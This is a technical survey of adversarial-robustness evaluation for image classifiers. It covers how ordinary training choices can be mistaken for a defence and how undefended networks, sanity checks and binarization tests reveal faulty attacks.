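| Too few examples | Simple MNIST network | Robustness takes more examples, but fewer with thresholds |
| Link to noise | PGD-trained MNIST network | Robustness to small changes improves, robustness to noise doesn't |

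The relabelling result matters most for deciding whether an undefended network's errors come from the data or from its own weights, but it was obtained with networks far larger than the usual baseline. A small network with 80% clean accuracy may have learned fewer of the fragile features that helped the larger ones reach 95.3%. Repeating the fixed-rule version of the experiment with a small network as both source and learner would test this directly, with little compute.

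## Which ordinary training choices can be mistaken for a defence?

Undefended networks can differ in every other choice about how they are built and trained. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, and Gavrikov and Keuper, in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, both trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 without a defence. The longer preprint of the first paper, *First line of defense* (2024), lists training settings that differ from those in the second.

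| Setting or result | Suresh and colleagues | Gavrikov and Keuper |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 200 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | – | 0.1 |
| Stated augmentation | – | horizontal flips |
| Clean accuracy | 91.26% | 90.26% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | 12.41% | 8.52% |

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and shares the rest among the classes, which discourages very confident predictions. The two networks have the same name and no defence, but there is a gap between them under attack, and we can't tell from the table which setting caused it.

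Changing the architecture has a much larger effect. Suresh and colleagues also tested undefended versions of VGG16, an older convolutional design, and EfficientNet-B0, a compact newer one. Their clean accuracies were within about a point of ResNet-20's, but under the same attack their accuracies were 43.83% and 42.24%, compared with 12% for ResNet-20. At this attack budget, which is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, switching from ResNet-20 to another ordinary network gives a gain that would look impressive if it came from a defence.

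### Weight decay and the scale of the loss

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient λ. It isn't obvious why this should affect robustness, because multiplying a linear classifier's weights and bias by ten leaves its boundary exactly where it was. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain the effect through the loss. For labels y of +1 or −1, the output w·x + b equals ‖w‖₂d(x), where d(x) is the signed distance from the image to the boundary. The cross-entropy loss is then

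$$\zeta\left(\|w\|_2\; y\,d(x)\right),\qquad \zeta(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z})$$

The size of the weights therefore sets the scale on which the loss measures distance. Suppose one training image lies a distance of 1 on the correct side of the boundary and another lies 0.1 on the wrong side. If ‖w‖₂ is 10, a small shift of the boundary changes the loss on the misclassified image about 16,000 times as much as the loss on the other. Training will tilt the boundary to classify a few difficult images correctly, even if this brings it close to the rest. If ‖w‖₂ is 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.06, so all images have almost equal influence and training increases the average distance to the boundary.

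Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive that average distance for two classes of equal size with means i and j:

$$d_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j-i\|\cos\theta$$

If the means of two classes are 10 apart, the average distance from the data to a linear classifier's boundary is 5 when the weight vector is parallel to the line joining the means, and 0.44 when it is tilted 85° from that line. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on every pair of MNIST digits at 81 regularisation strengths. Weak regularisation gave the lowest training error, intermediate regularisation the lowest test error, and strong regularisation the greatest distance. A researcher who tunes weight decay for clean accuracy will therefore choose a weaker setting than the most robust one.

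Adversarial training shifts the data instead of rescaling the loss. An ℓ2 attack of size ε moves each image straight towards the boundary, so the loss becomes

$$\zeta\left(\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)\right)$$

With ε = 0.5, an image at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary counts as if it were at 0.5, and an image at 0.3 counts as misclassified. For an ℓ∞ attack, the output shifts by ε‖w‖₁. A very large ε puts most of the training images on the wrong side of the boundary. Galloway and colleagues found that training became unstable and failed at ε = 0.5. Too much weight decay only makes the model underfit.

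### Threes and sevens

To test this account, Galloway and colleagues used logistic regression to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done when they reported 99% error under FGSM. They set the starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, then trained with ℓ2 weight decay. They also trained models from random weights.

| Model | Clean error | FGSM error, ε = 0.25 |
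|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended model | 1.6% | 99% |
| Starting weights from the average digits, untrained | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same starting weights, ℓ2 weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random starting weights, ℓ2 weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Random starting weights, ℓ1 weight decay | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training | about 4% | about 29% |

FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear model, so the fall in error under attack from 99% to 59% is a real gain in robustness and not a failure of the attack. But not all of the gain came from weight decay, because the hand-made starting weights had already cut the error to about 60% before any training. The runs from random weights better isolate the effect of the penalty, and error under attack still fell by 35 points with an ℓ2 penalty and 56 with an ℓ1 penalty, which directly limits ‖w‖₁. In each case clean error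 more than doubled.

FGSM training did even better against FGSM attacks. Galloway and colleagues then attacked the models by setting a few pixels to full brightness. About 20 pixels were enough to defeat the FGSM-trained model, while the undefended model and the one with ℓ2 weight decay held up much better. This comparison put the FGSM-trained model at a disadvantage because the researchers picked the pixels using the largest and smallest weights of that model and of one with a strong ℓ1 penalty. Choosing pixels separately for each model might have narrowed the gap.

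### A small network against a wide one

For CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers and an output layer, adapted from the CleverHans tutorials. They trained it with label smoothing and ℓ2 weight decay of 0.001, but without ordinary data augmentation. The network has 184,800 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the PGD-trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues.

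This small network was defended by adversarial training. It was trained for 50 epochs on ordinary examples and then for 200 on PGD examples, and this schedule appears to apply to the versions with and without weight decay. The results below therefore compare two adversarially trained networks. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, repeatedly picks the pair of input values with the most influence on a chosen wrong class and pushes both to the extreme.

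| Test | Small network with weight decay | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budgets up to about 40/255 | less accurate | more accurate |
| PGD, larger ℓ∞ budgets | more accurate | less accurate |
| 26% of values randomly swapped | 63.1% accuracy | 31.7% accuracy |
| JSMA on 1% of values, 10 images | 20% attack success | 33% attack success |
| JSMA on 1% of values, 100 images | 26.9% attack success | 28.4% attack success |

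The small network's advantage at large ℓ∞ budgets is doubtful. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 40/255 from its random starting point. Above a budget of 40/255, where the ranking also changes, the attack cannot reach the whole allowed region. The small network's advantage under JSMA shrank from 13 points to 1.5 when the sample grew from 10 images to 100. Only the result for swapped pixels is large and stable, but the swaps are random, so they test robustness to corruption rather than to a worst-case attack.

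Gradient masking can also distort rankings in several norms. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks whose gradients were masked for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. It scored higher under an ℓ2 PGD attack than a network trained against ℓ2 attacks.

The WideResNet also differs from the small network in depth, width and normalisation, so the table is weak evidence about weight decay. The two versions of the small network are more comparable. Under PGD, the version with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate at budgets below 16/255, but less accurate at larger budgets. Weight decay seems to have helped adversarial training modestly. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports this, reporting that robust accuracy was 5.06 points lower without weight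 decay.

### Weight decay without adversarial training

Strong weight decay can make an undefended network look robust to a short attack. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with weight decay that increased during training. Under a five-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network without regularisation. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%, so the weight decay had made adversarial examples slower to find but had not removed them.

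They also compared several kinds of regularisation at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Their corrected attacks fix two faults in the gradients. When the loss is too close to zero to give a usable gradient, the attack targets the second most likely class. It also replaces ReLU and max pooling with smooth approximations when computing gradients, but not when computing the network's output.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Corrected FGSM | PGD | Corrected PGD |
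|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Weight decay | 93.64% | 31.47% | 20.31% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Increasing weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% | 36.46% | 1.85% | 0.63% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.75% | 24.93% | 23.18% | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% | 66.46% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

In a study that used only FGSM, strong weight decay would appear to more than double robust accuracy and to work much better than a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. PGD reverses this ranking. *Volumization as a Natural Generalization of Weight Decay* (2020) found no benefit from weight decay even under FGSM. Weight decay performed about as well as no regularisation for a two-layer MNIST network, and worse for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

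The linear result doesn't carry over well to networks because their boundaries can bend. In a linear model, one angle determines the average distance to the boundary, and small weights are enough to control it. Even when a network's total weight is moderate, its boundary can still lie close to each image in some direction.

Training without weight decay can also inflate a score. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, multiplying the weights in each of l layers by a factor c multiplies the logits by cˡ. With four layers, weights 1.5 times as large give logits about five times as large. The predicted labels stay the same, but the loss is more likely to round to zero. Lee and Chandrakasan measured the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Fixing the zero-loss problem lowered the network's accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 points without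 regularisation and by 4.48 points with weight decay.

### Training on altered images

Data augmentation changes the training distribution. A network trained on shifted digits will usually do better when tested on shifted digits, and a researcher could credit that gain to a defence. Mu and Gilmer measured how far such gains spread to other corruptions. They wrote 31 corruptions and chose 15 of them for MNIST-C. They trained a simple convolutional network on clean digits, then trained it further on all the corruptions except one and tested it on the one left out.

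| Tested corruption | Clean digits only | All other corruptions | Tested corruption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.33% | 87.39% | 99.07% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 73.98% | 99.11% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 96.57% | 99.29% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 94.99% | 99.33% |
| Scaling | 96.01% | 85.40% | 99.39% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% | 99.28% |

Accuracy rose on nine of the 15 corruptions and fell on six. The average rose from 90.7% to 92.2%, but only because of translation; on the other 14 corruptions, it fell from 93.1% to 92.5%. Translation may have benefited from training on rotated, sheared and rescaled digits, which also move strokes away from their usual positions, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell on scaling, another geometric change. Mu and Gilmer conclude more firmly that training on a benchmark's own corruptions makes it useless as a test of unfamiliar conditions, since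 the network then scores about 99% on each corruption.

None of this measures robustness to an attacker. The table of ResNet-20 scores in Suresh and colleagues' paper is more relevant. It includes a network trained with patch Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to part of each training image. At 1/255, this network scored higher than the undefended one under FGSM (50.36% versus 42.86%) and PGD (31.50% versus 27.03%). Under AutoAttack it scored lower (11.38% versus 12.41%). The augmented network's scores seem to come from an earlier study, so the one-point loss means little, but the apparent gain disappeared under AutoAttack, the strongest attack.

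Crops and flips don't protect a network at the usual perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues used both when they trained a wide network in the ordinary way, and it still failed. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise can move the decision boundary somewhat further away, so an augmented baseline may differ from an unaugmented one at very small budgets.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. It makes training easier, and most researchers treat it as an ordinary part of a network. But the simple account of weight decay no longer holds when a network uses it, because doubling the weights just before a normalisation step leaves the step's output almost unchanged. Galloway and colleagues exclude batch normalisation from their analysis for this reason.

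Lee and Chandrakasan trained matching networks with and without batch normalisation, using random crops and flips but no explicit regularisation. They used the small CIFAR-10 network described above and an 11-layer VGG network trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Data | Batch normalisation | Clean | PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
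| CIFAR-10 | no | 84.75% | 2.55% | 1.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 87.09% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| TinyImageNet | no | 50.32% | 7.94% | 4.22% |
| TinyImageNet | yes | 50.72% | 0.64% | 0.48% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with batch normalisation was less accurate than the one without it under the corrected attack, although it had scored more than twice as high under PGD. Nearly all of the change came from fixing the attack's zero-loss problem. On TinyImageNet, the normalised network did worse under both attacks. The corrected scores are so low that neither version counts as robust.

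Extra width can also be mistaken for a defence. When Lee and Chandrakasan made the small CIFAR-10 network 16 times as wide, its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 rose by 10.14 points. Under the corrected attack, the difference was 0.41 points.

### Padding and kernel size

Gavrikov and Keuper varied the padding in every convolutional layer of ResNet-20. Besides the usual border of zeros, they tried mirroring the image at its edge, repeating the outermost pixel, and wrapping around to the opposite side. They also varied the width of the filters, or kernels, and averaged ten training runs for each setting. They measured the accuracy of these undefended networks under AutoAttack at 1/255.

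| Kernel width | Zeros | Mirrored | Repeated | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.52% | 5.79% | 4.90% | 4.69% |
| 5 | 17.69% | 12.33% | 11.12% | 10.44% |
| 7 | 29.06% | 24.35% | 24.55% | 17.86% |
| 9 | 39.18% | 34.81% | 36.39% | 30.52% |

Zero padding scored highest at every width. This may be because an attacker can't alter the zeros, whereas the other three methods copy real pixels into the border, so a perturbation to one of those pixels enters the calculation more than once. The attacks did concentrate unusually large or small changes near the image edges.

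Widening the kernels from 3 to 9 raised accuracy under attack by about 31 points and lowered clean accuracy by only two, from 90.26% to 88.22%. It also gave each filter nine times as many weights, so the gain could come from kernel size or from added capacity. At the larger attack budget of 8/255, every combination without adversarial training fell below the 10% expected from guessing. With adversarial training, kernel width hardly mattered, and accuracy at the same budget was 36.88% at width 3 and 37.49% at width 9.

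Removing the padding lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack's first attack from 15.23% to 9.80%. Gavrikov and Keuper also tried removing the padding and enlarging the images to 48×48 pixels, either by interpolation or by generating new surroundings. They report 0.20% accuracy for both methods and identical figures on every other test, which suggests that one set of results was copied by mistake.

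### A first layer that filters noise

Suresh and colleagues present an architectural change as a defence. They replace a network's first layer with 256 filters of 15×15 pixels, followed by max pooling over 5×5 squares. In ResNet-20, the original first layer has 16 filters of 3×3 pixels, so the change increases that layer's weights from 432 to 172,800. The wide filters are meant to average over many pixels and the pooling to discard fine detail, so that less of the perturbation reaches later layers.

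Combining pooling, wide kernels and extra filters raised ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.41% to 55.14% at a perturbation size of 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 91.26% to 83.09%. Suresh and colleagues also tested the changes separately under PGD, where the original network's accuracy was 27.22%. Pooling alone raised it to 45.37%, wide kernels alone to 45.54%, extra filters alone to 29.91%, and all three together to 59.93%. The effects were not additive, since adding filters to wide kernels without pooling lowered accuracy from 45.54% to 40.12%.

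The preprint's supplement tests larger budgets:

| ε | Original, PGD | Original, AutoAttack | New first layer, PGD | New first layer, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 26.26% | 11.40% | 60.23% | 55.23% |
| 2/255 | 3.55% | 0.06% | 36.79% | 27.12% |
| 4/255 | 0.02% | 0.00% | 11.02% | 2.97% |
| 8/255 | – | – | 0.85% | 0.00% |

The new layer does seem to move the nearest errors slightly further away. However, an AutoAttack budget of less than 2/255, or two steps of an 8-bit pixel value, is enough to fool the modified network on more than half of the images it classifies correctly without an attack. On TinyImageNet, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 by only four points and lowered clean accuracy by almost nine. Suresh and colleagues say that on ImageNet the layer gives no robustness without adversarial training.

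They also report that the new layer beats adversarial training, which scored 36.47% under AutoAttack in their table. The adversarially trained network had trained on perturbations of 8/255, and its score looks like a result at 8/255 too, since it is almost the same as the 36.88% that Gavrikov and Keuper measured at that budget on an adversarially trained ResNet-20 with similar clean accuracy. If so, the table compares the new layer at 1/255 with adversarial training at 8/255, where the new layer scores zero.

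Neither Suresh and colleagues nor Gavrikov and Keuper describe an adaptive attack. AutoAttack is a good standard test, and its Square Attack needs no gradients, but the pooling layer should also be tested separately. Max pooling sends the gradient only through the largest value in each square, and a perturbation can change which value is largest. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 did this in 20.60% of pooling squares, while it switched only 7.73% of ReLUs on or off. An adaptive attack on the new first layer could use Lee and Chandrakasan's smooth substitute for pooling, with more steps and restarts. The collapse in accuracy at 8/255 shows that AutoAttack can succeed despite the layer, so an adaptive attack might lower the 55% accuracy at 1/255 without reducing it to zero.

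### What to report about a baseline

The report should give readers enough detail to rebuild the baseline. It should list each layer's kernel sizes, number of filters, pooling, padding and normalisation, as well as the input resolution and any rescaling. It should also list the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of epochs, random seeds, and the strength of weight decay, label smoothing and dropout. The report should say "none" where a setting is absent, because a missing entry for augmentation, for example, could mean either no augmentation or an unmentioned default.

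The rule for choosing the final weights also matters. Gavrikov and Keuper used the weights from the last epoch for their undefended networks, but for adversarial training they used those from the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD attack on the test images. Testing at several perturbation budgets, including very small ones, shows whether a training choice only moves the decision boundary slightly or protects the network at the budget the defence is meant for.

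Augmentation often justifies a second baseline. Suppose a study measures accuracy on noisy images for all four combinations of augmentation and a defence:

| Training | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 60% | 70% |
| Augmentation | 72% | 74% |

The defence adds 10 points on its own, but only two when both networks are trained with augmentation, which many researchers would use anyway. If the study reported only the defended network with augmentation and the undefended one without it, the defence would seem to add 14 points.

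## How does an undefended network show whether an attack works?

An undefended network can serve as a positive control in a robustness study, like the sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory tests alongside its patients' samples. If that sample comes back negative, the test is faulty and the patients' negative results mean nothing. Ordinary training reliably produces networks that are fragile at the usual perturbation budgets, so an attack that can't fool an undefended network has a bug or poor settings. Its failure on a defended network is therefore no evidence for the defence.

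DeepSec, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, failed this control. Its developers reported that FGSM fooled their undefended MNIST network on 30.4% of images at ε = 0.3. At the same ε, FGSM had reduced the accuracy of a small network of Mądry and colleagues to 6.4%. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, reimplemented FGSM and reached a 66% success rate on DeepSec's model. Chance can't explain the gap, because when he ran DeepSec's version 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which puts 66% almost five standard deviations away. A defence that kept 70% accuracy against DeepSec's FGSM would have done no better than the undefended network.

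*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) includes a control that worked. PGD with 100 steps reduced an undefended wide residual network's accuracy on 100 test images to 0%, while the same attack left an adversarially trained network with 48%. The 0% result makes the 48% more believable but doesn't prove it, because a defence can disable an attack that works well on other networks.

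### When the gradient rounds to zero

Gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients vanish or mislead, doesn't require a defence. Rounding alone can produce it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit depends only on the softmax outputs p and the correct class y:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has a logit 110 higher than the other. Softmax should give the wrong class a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for the wrong class and exactly 1 for the correct one. Both logit gradients are then zero, and so are the pixel gradients, because backpropagation computes them by multiplying the logit gradients by other factors. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM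 returns the original image, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

Rounding distorts the gradient well before the gap reaches 110. At a gap of about 17, the correct class's softmax output rounds to 1, while the wrong class's output is still a tiny positive number. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still changes the pixels, but only to raise the wrong logit, not to lower the correct one as well.

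An ordinary network can reach such gaps just by having large weights, which enlarge the logits without changing any predicted label. In a four-layer ReLU network with no biases, multiplying every weight by 1.78 would increase an image's logit gap from 11 to 110. The image would still have the same adversarial examples, but FGSM could no longer find any of them.

A loss built from logits avoids the problem. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, give the version for untargeted attacks, which the attacker tries to lower:

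$$\max\left(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\ 0\right)$$

This loss equals the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, so a gap of 110 gives a loss of 110. Its gradient is 1 for the correct logit and −1 for the highest wrong one, whatever the size of the gap, so a step lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong one. The loss reaches zero when the two logits are equal, which is where the label changes.

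Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on undefended networks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Two compute the same difference between the target class and the highest-scoring other class, one from softmax outputs and the other from logits. In 1,000 trials on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes and no fixed limit on perturbation size, the softmax version succeeded 44% of the time and the logit version every time. A researcher who used only the softmax version would see an undefended network seem to withstand more than half of the attacks.

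### Success on the control is not enough

Defensive distillation saturated the softmax in the defended network only. During training, it divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. Training still pushes the softmax outputs towards 0 and 1, so the logits grow to make up for the division. At test time the division stops, but the logits remain large. Carlini and Wagner used a temperature of 100 and added up the absolute values of each image's logits. This sum averaged 5.8 in the undistilled network and 482 in the distilled one. Attacks that had worked on the undistilled network computed gradients of zero on the distilled one.

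The paper's own attacks, which used a loss on logit differences, succeeded on every image for both networks. The table gives the average perturbation size needed to reach a random target class.

| Network | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 1.76 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Distilled | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the attack needed perturbations about 80% larger to fool the distilled network than the undistilled one. The success rate doesn't show this difference because it was 100% on both networks. The gain is still too small to matter at the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031), because the average ℓ∞ perturbation for the distilled network is below that limit. Without results for the undistilled network, a reader could not tell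 how much of the perturbation size on either dataset was due to the defence.

Some older attacks fail even when the gradient is restored. If an attacker divides the distilled network's logits by the temperature again, the gradients no longer vanish, yet FGSM still fails, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. One version of JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time, already used logits, but it failed because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. Changing a logit from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the prediction, but it can make the attack skip a useful pixel, and distillation magnifies such changes.

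### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that use a weakened or undefended model, or that compare an attack with a stronger version of itself.

One way to check an attack is to remove the defence and keep everything else. Suppose a researcher adds a noise filter to a network's input and then changes the activation function to recover some lost accuracy. The researcher can test the attack on a network that has the new activation function but no filter. Nothing in this network is meant to stop an attack, so if the attack fails, the activation function must be interfering, and the researcher has to fix the attack before testing the filter. An off-the-shelf undefended network would not reveal the fault, because it lacks the new activation function. For a defence with random components, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing one random choice and confirming that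 the attack then succeeds. If a defence has an adjustable strength, turning it down should make the network vulnerable. Anyone who invents an attack should also try it on a model already known to be insecure, or build one for the purpose.

An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack because it can correct its direction. If PGD does worse than FGSM, PGD probably has a bug or an unsuitable step size. Plotting the loss at each step for a single image often shows which. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a transfer attack because it uses more knowledge of the network, but direct PGD did worse than a transfer attack on the undefended wide network of Mądry and colleagues.

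A larger attack budget should never raise a network's accuracy, and accuracy should eventually fall to chance or below as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The network must give all of these squares the same label, which is correct for only 10% of images when ten classes are equally common. Higher accuracy at that budget means that the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. DeepSec's MNIST results violated the first expectation, as Carlini noticed, because the attack succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. Accuracy also rose again at large budgets for some of the undefended CIFAR-10 networks that Kunhardt and colleagues attacked with FGSM.

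Finally, doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples. If it does, the search stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one pixel level each, though some needed a million. Lee and Chandrakasan's network with increasing weight decay looked slightly robust under a five-step attack that would have failed this check.

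The checks differ in what they can detect. Against the network with a gap of 110, PGD started from the clean image leaves it unchanged, so doubling the steps makes no difference and the attack appears to have converged. FGSM leaves the image unchanged too, so the two attacks give the same result, which is suspicious but inconclusive. The larger budget reveals the fault, because accuracy stays at its clean level even at 0.5. Random search can also reveal it, if it finds errors that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a few hundred thousand samples per image on about a hundred images. They call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a worthless defence could probably pass every item and the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues does not satisfy them all.

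### Faults that leave a trace

Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work by defining six indicators that a program can compute from an attack's calculations. Each indicator is linked to a known way that attacks fail.

| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The image's gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 |
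| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but ended on an image that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far still improved by at least 1% of its range in the last ten steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute network but not the target |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation |

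Silent success is a common programming error in which an attack returns the last image of its search and discards any adversarial example it found earlier. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including CleverHans.

They then repeated the evaluations of seven defences that other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed, and fixed the problems the indicators pointed to. Each accuracy below comes from 100 test images, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST.

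| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all activation | Very uneven loss | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Loss changes with each run | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten PGD steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector | Tiny gradients, no convergence | 77% | 1% |
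| JPEG compression | Attack on the undefended network | 74% | 1% |
| Added rejection class | No convergence | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered for the undefended network or the adversarially trained one. The undefended network therefore also serves as a check on the indicators. If they had triggered for an ordinary network that PGD fooled on every image, they would have been useless for telling good evaluations from bad ones.

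The distillation result also shows how much an attack's success depends on its loss function. AutoAttack's PGD left the distilled network with 99% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 0% when it used a loss based on logits. The 99% accuracy suggests that this was an MNIST network, which Pintor and colleagues would have attacked with a budget of 0.5. If so, we could reject that score as a measure of robustness even without the logit result, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square.

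If no indicator is triggered, that shows only that the attack avoided six known faults. A triggered indicator also needs careful interpretation. Pintor and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's searches on six published robust classifiers and found that unconstrained attacks failed on at least two of ten images for each classifier. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the search can get stuck, but not how many more errors a better search would find at 8/255, where the allowed region is far smaller.

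### Planting an adversarial example

A separate undefended network can't show whether the defence has disabled the attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by building the positive control out of the defended network itself. Their binarization test keeps every layer except the last and gives the network a new task that it is certain to fail under a competent attack. For each test image, the steps are:

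1. Draw random perturbed copies of the image, some well inside the allowed region and some exactly on its edge.
2. Run all the copies and the original through the defended network, and record the values that reach its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the study's own attack from the original image, with the original budget, and see whether it finds anything in the second class.

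Every edge copy is within the budget and has a different label from the original image, so each is an adversarial example. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. Without this rescaling, an attack that fails on the real network because of saturation could pass the test on a version with small logits.

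Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose robustness stronger attacks had cut by at least 12%. The original attacks failed it for 11 of them. One of these defences, from Sarkar and colleagues, had not been broken before, and its original attack scored 0.04. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to a mistake in the code, which let the batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. Freezing the statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the network's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

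Defences that reject suspicious images need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples must get past the detector, but a detector designed for a different task may reject so few images that an attack can pass without taking it into account. In the inverted version, the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that also imitated the internal features of a normal image scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

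Two faulty evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack pushed each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because the rebuilt classifier is always right about the original image. In the other, of a defence by Zhang and Wang, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

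It is therefore essential to compare the attack with random guessing. If 1% of the allowed region belongs to the second class, 100 random guesses find it 63% of the time, so a gradient attack that also scores 63% has done no better than chance. Zimmermann and colleagues start with the hardest version of the test, relax it until the study's attack scores close to 1, and then check that random guessing does much worse. They make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge copies. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, this lowered the scores of ordinary PGD and AutoAttack's first search, while FAB kept a perfect score. FAB was also the best attack on the real defence, reducing its accuracy to 0.71%, compared with 32.32% for PGD and 8.16% for AutoAttack's first search.

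An attack with a low score can still work. Four of the 13 improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences. Passing doesn't guarantee that an attack is strong enough either, since the real network's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The test works most directly for networks with a linear last layer, which includes nearly all small convolutional baselines. A defence in the last layer needs its own version of the test.

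### Examples made for another network

In all these checks, the researcher attacks the undefended network to learn about the attack. DeepSec instead used its undefended network to evaluate defenses. It generated adversarial examples against that network, tested each defended network on the same images, and presented the results as white-box robustness. Carlini compares this to judging one cipher with an attack designed for another. The images contain changes chosen for the undefended network's weights, and a defended network with other weights may be just as easy to fool with different changes.

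The design also distorted comparisons between attacks. DeepSec included a one-step attack towards the least likely class and an iterative version of it. The iterative attack fooled the network defended by PGD training on 163 images and the one-step attack on about 52, but DeepSec reported a higher success rate for the one-step attack, 39% compared with 16.3%. This happened because DeepSec replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended network, which were 134 out of 1,000 for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one.

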